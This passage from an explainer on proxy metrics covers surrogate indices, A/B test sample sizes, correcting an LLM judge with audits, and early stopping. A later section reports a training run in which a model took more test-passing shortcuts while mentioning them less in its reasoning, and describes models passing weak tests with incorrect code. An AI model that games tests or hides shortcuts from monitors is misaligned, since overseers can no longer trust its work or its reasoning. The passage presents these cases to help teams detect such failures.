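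*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind the forecast. First, the new test must assign users at random, or at least leave no hidden differences between the groups. Second, the early measurements must capture the change's whole effect on the outcome, which is Prentice's criterion. Third, the link between the early measurements and the outcome must be the same in the old data as in the new test. An assistant that solves problems faster but in a ruder tone could break the second assumption, because the three categories in the example don't record rudeness. A price rise since last year could break the third. Adding early measurements makes the second assumption easier to defend, but it doesn't remove hidden factors that affect both the measurements and the outcome. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) addresses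 that problem by using many past experiments, each with a small effect.

The index has done well in at least one long check. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared its forecast with 18 months of actual revenue. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on the real figures. Early revenue was useful for forecasting later revenue, but choosing whom to target simply by maximising revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

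### Testing a new version

Even a well-validated proxy can fail on the next change, so a team still has to measure the outcome when it can. Suppose a new version of a support assistant gives fuller answers. Before testing it, the team writes down the outcome it will use to judge the version. It might count a case as resolved if the order is in the right state and the customer hasn't come back about the same problem within ten days. If the team doesn't choose the outcome in advance, it could search the dashboard afterwards for a metric that improved. With twelve independent metrics and a version that changes nothing, there is about a 26% chance that at least one shows a statistically significant rise.

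The team also chooses a guardrail margin, the largest fall in the resolution rate it would accept in return for the change's other benefits. For a company with 100,000 cases a month, a margin of one percentage point allows up to 1,000 more unsolved problems a month, so choosing the margin involves weighing the effect on customers as well as the statistics.

The margin largely determines how many users the test needs. The table uses the sample-size formula from the beginning, with $z = 1.96$ and an 80% chance of success.

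| Purpose of the test | Users in each group |
|---|---|
| Detect 10 extra words per answer (standard deviation 120) | about 2,300 |
| Detect a fall in resolution from 70% to 68% | about 8,400 |
| Rule out a fall of one point, if the true change is zero | about 33,000 |

A test can therefore be large enough for the proxy but much too small for the outcome. With 2,300 users in each group, the team would probably detect a 10-word increase in answer length. But if resolution had fallen by two points, the team would get a significant result only about 31% of the time, so finding no significant fall would be very weak evidence that resolution hadn't fallen.

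A change passes the guardrail only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its effect on resolution lies above −1 point. With 33,000 users in each group, the interval extends about 0.7 points either side of the estimate. An observed fall of 0.2 points passes, since the true fall is unlikely to exceed 0.9 points. An observed fall of 0.5 points isn't statistically significant, but it fails because the true fall could be as large as 1.2 points.

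Small losses can still add up. Ten releases that each lower resolution by half a point could all pass their tests and together leave the assistant five points worse. A team can catch this by keeping a small group of users on an old version for several months, or by testing the current version against last year's.

Random assignment should usually be by user rather than by conversation, because one bad answer can affect whether the same person comes back. The team must then wait until each user's outcome is known. If the test accepts new users for 14 days and resolution takes ten days to confirm, the full result is available on day 24. On day 14, only users from the first four days have complete outcomes. If the team checks the results five times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%, unless it uses a stricter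 threshold for each check.

Finally, the team looks at groups of users whom the change might affect differently. If resolution rises by half a point for 90% of users and falls by four points for the other 10%, the average hardly moves. The second group might be people who write in their second language and struggle with longer answers. Detecting a four-point fall takes about 2,100 users from that group in each arm, or roughly 21,000 users per arm overall. The team should name a few such groups in advance, because if it checks 20 groups at the 5% level, it should expect one false alarm even when nothing has changed.

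### What to do when the proxy and the outcome disagree

The table applies when a higher proxy value should mean a better assistant and the test was large enough to show whether each measure rose or fell.

| Proxy | Outcome | Likely explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | The proxy worked for this change | Release |
| Up | Down | The change raised the proxy without helping users | Don't release, and stop relying on the proxy for similar changes |
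| Down | Up | The change helped in a way the proxy misses | Release, and don't try to win back the lost proxy score |
| Down | Down | The change made the assistant worse | Don't release, and consider using the proxy as an early warning |

The outcome determines the decision in every row. The proxy is still useful because it is usually available first and can help explain the result. For example, if answers got shorter while resolution rose, the team might read some of them and find that the key step now comes in the first sentence.

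The case in which the proxy falls and the outcome rises is probably the easiest to misread. A team that has promised its managers more messages per user may see a version that solves problems in fewer messages as a failure. Similarly, a drop in queries per session at Bing could mean that users were finding what they needed in fewer queries.

When a change's effect on the outcome is unclear, the team can extend the test or reject the change. If the change targeted the proxy directly, the team should be especially wary of releasing it because the proxy improved. Rewording a button might raise message counts indirectly, but instructing the assistant to end every reply with a question will almost certainly raise them, whether or not it helps users.

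Recording which row each test falls into gives a rough version of the check by Tripuraneni and colleagues. If the proxy and the outcome move in the same direction in 14 of 20 tests, the proxy looks useful, though chance alone would produce at least that many matches about 6% of the time.

### Correcting a cheap judge with an audit

An LLM judge can assess every conversation at little cost, but it may be too generous. A team can correct for this by carefully checking a small random sample. Suppose the judge counts 78% of all conversations as resolved. In an audit of 400, the judge had counted 77% as resolved, but the auditors find that only 69% were. The judge was therefore eight points too high in the audit, and the corrected estimate for all conversations is 78 − 8 = 70%. In general,

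$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's rate overall} + (\text{true rate in audit} - \text{judge's rate in audit})$$

The audit alone gives an estimate of the resolution rate, 69%, but adding the judge makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the judge wrongly approved 11% of the audited conversations and wrongly rejected 3%. The corrected estimate then has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, compared with 4.5 for the audit alone. To get the same precision without the judge, the team would have to audit about 640 conversations instead of 400. A more accurate judge would save more auditing. If it wrongly approved 4% and wrongly rejected 1%, the margin would be about 2.2 points.

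The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the audit. Since a transcript can't show whether a promised refund went out, auditors need access to payment records or contact with the customer. The sample must also be random. If auditors look only at conversations that ended in a complaint, they will find many failures, but they can't estimate how often the judge is wrong about customers who left without complaining.

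When comparing two versions, the team has to audit both, because the judge's error can change between them. Suppose the judge's resolution rate rises from 78% to 80% after a release, but the new version writes more confidently and the judge now overstates the rate by 12 points instead of 8. True resolution has fallen from 70% to 68%, but a team that applied the old eight-point correction would report a rise to 72%. Such a change in the judge's error is most likely after training on the judge's own verdicts. Both corrected rates also have a margin of error, so detecting a two-point difference would require a much larger audit than 400 conversations per version.

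### When to stop training

To catch overoptimisation, developers can save a copy of the model at regular intervals during training and test each copy on tasks that are not used in training and whose outcomes can be checked reliably. For example, a program can check orders placed in a simulated shop. The table shows an invented training run.

| Training step | Average reward | Held-out tasks solved |
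|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 61% |
| 500 | 0.8 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 69% |
| 1,500 | 1.6 | 68% |
| 2,000 | 1.8 | 64% |

The last copy has the highest reward, but the copy from step 1,000 solves the most tasks. The developer can't be sure of this at step 1,500. With 500 test tasks, each percentage has a margin of error of about four points, so a fall from 69% to 68% could be noise. Waiting for another result or two before stopping uses some computing time but does no other harm, because the earlier copies still exist.

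Picking the best of many copies also favours one that was lucky on those tasks. The developer should therefore measure the chosen copy again on fresh tasks before quoting its success rate, and shouldn't use the fresh tasks to choose between copies.

The held-out tasks need to resemble real use. If they all involve returns of a single item, they won't reveal that the model has become worse at orders with several items. They also need to measure success differently from the reward. New programming problems with the same kind of weak tests can show whether a model has memorised the old problems, but a model that has learned to pass weak tests with incorrect code will do well on the new ones too.

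### Why the monitored measure should stay out of training

When a monitor reveals a fault in a model, developers may be tempted to add the monitor's score to the reward. The model can then raise its score either by dropping the bad behaviour or by hiding it from the monitor, and developers can no longer tell from the score which it learned.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which this seems to have happened. A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it is about to take a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem, which is useful to anyone monitoring the model. In this run, the training process had access to the written reasoning and put direct pressure on it.

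Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's figures. During training, terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. A developer who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. Google also examined the solutions, so it could see that the problem had not shrunk.

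In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the process that scored the model, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. This evidence comes from one small run and one comparison, and the run wasn't part of any production model, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

Similarly, a team might monitor how often customers tell a support assistant "that didn't help" and then train the assistant to make this message rarer. The assistant could learn to solve more problems, or to end conversations before customers have tried the advice. It would be safer to train the assistant on whether the customer's order ends up in the correct state, and to use complaints, repeat contacts and audits only for monitoring.

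Keeping a monitor out of training means giving up information that could improve the model. Developers can still use the monitor to find and fix the cause of a fault, for example by correcting a reward that a shortcut can satisfy. But each time they choose a version because it did well on the monitor, they are to some extent optimizing for that measure too. The effect is much weaker than that of training, which may score millions of answers, but after many rounds of choosing it is worth adding a new monitor or fresh test cases.

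### Cost, delay and small samples

Auditing 400 conversations at six minutes each takes one person a full working week, so a small team may reasonably question whether it is worthwhile. A team should repeat the audit after retraining the model, changing the judge or starting to use the proxy as a target, but it doesn't need to for every change of wording. It can also save effort by drawing more of its audits from the kinds of conversation that the judge often gets wrong, such as those that end in silence, provided it weights each kind by its share of all conversations when it calculates the overall rate.

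Waiting for late outcomes gives more reliable results but slows development. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examined this trade-off at Netflix and concluded that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the benefit of running more tests outweighs the loss of reliability. As a hypothetical example, suppose one idea in five is good. A company that waits for the final outcome tests 20 ideas a year and finds all four good ones. A company that relies on an early forecast tests 80 ideas a year, of which 16 are good, and finds 13 of them even if it misses three.

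The argument for deciding faster is weaker if bad releases do lasting harm, because a faster company also makes more bad releases. A staged release is a reasonable compromise. The team decides provisionally on the early figures, keeps a random group of users on the old version, and reverses the release if the later outcome is bad. It can then compare each forecast with the result. The simplest forecast is what Sigerson and colleagues call an "autosurrogate", the short-run effect on a metric multiplied by a conversion factor. If these forecasts repeatedly predict gains of one point but the actual gains average 0.4, the team knows to lower the conversion factor.

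Weak statistical power is the hardest of these problems to solve. A company with 1,000 new users a week would need 66 weeks to collect 33,000 users in each of two groups. With a margin of three points instead of one, it would need about 3,700 in each group, which would take a manageable seven or eight weeks. But the company would have to admit that it can't rule out a two-point fall.

Running both versions on the same stored tasks often requires a smaller sample than an A/B test, because the difficulty of the tasks then affects both versions equally. Suppose the old version solves 70% of tasks and the new one 68%, and they differ on 10% of tasks, with 6% solved only by the old version and 4% only by the new one. About 2,000 tasks are enough to detect the difference, compared with 8,400 users in each group of an A/B test. However, stored tasks can't be used to measure how real customers would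 respond to the new answers.

A team can also combine a noisy outcome with a proxy. Chou derives a method that gives the proxy more weight if its effects correlated with the outcome's in past experiments. In a simple version, the team weights each estimate of the change in the outcome by one over its squared standard error. Suppose the proxy rises and, based on past tests of similar changes, the team predicts that resolution will improve by 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.4. The new test shows resolution falling by 0.5 points. With 2,300 users in each group, the test's standard error is about 1.35 points, and the combined estimate is a gain of 0.2. With 33,000 in each group, the standard error is 0.36, and the combined estimate is a loss of 0.1.

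The calculation assumes that the two errors are independent and that the 0.4 is accurate, so that figure should come from past tests. Chou adds that if a proxy is excellent and large tests are costly, a company should run more and smaller tests than it would with a poor proxy. A team without past tests has no sound basis for this figure and should first run a few larger tests to find out how good its proxy is.
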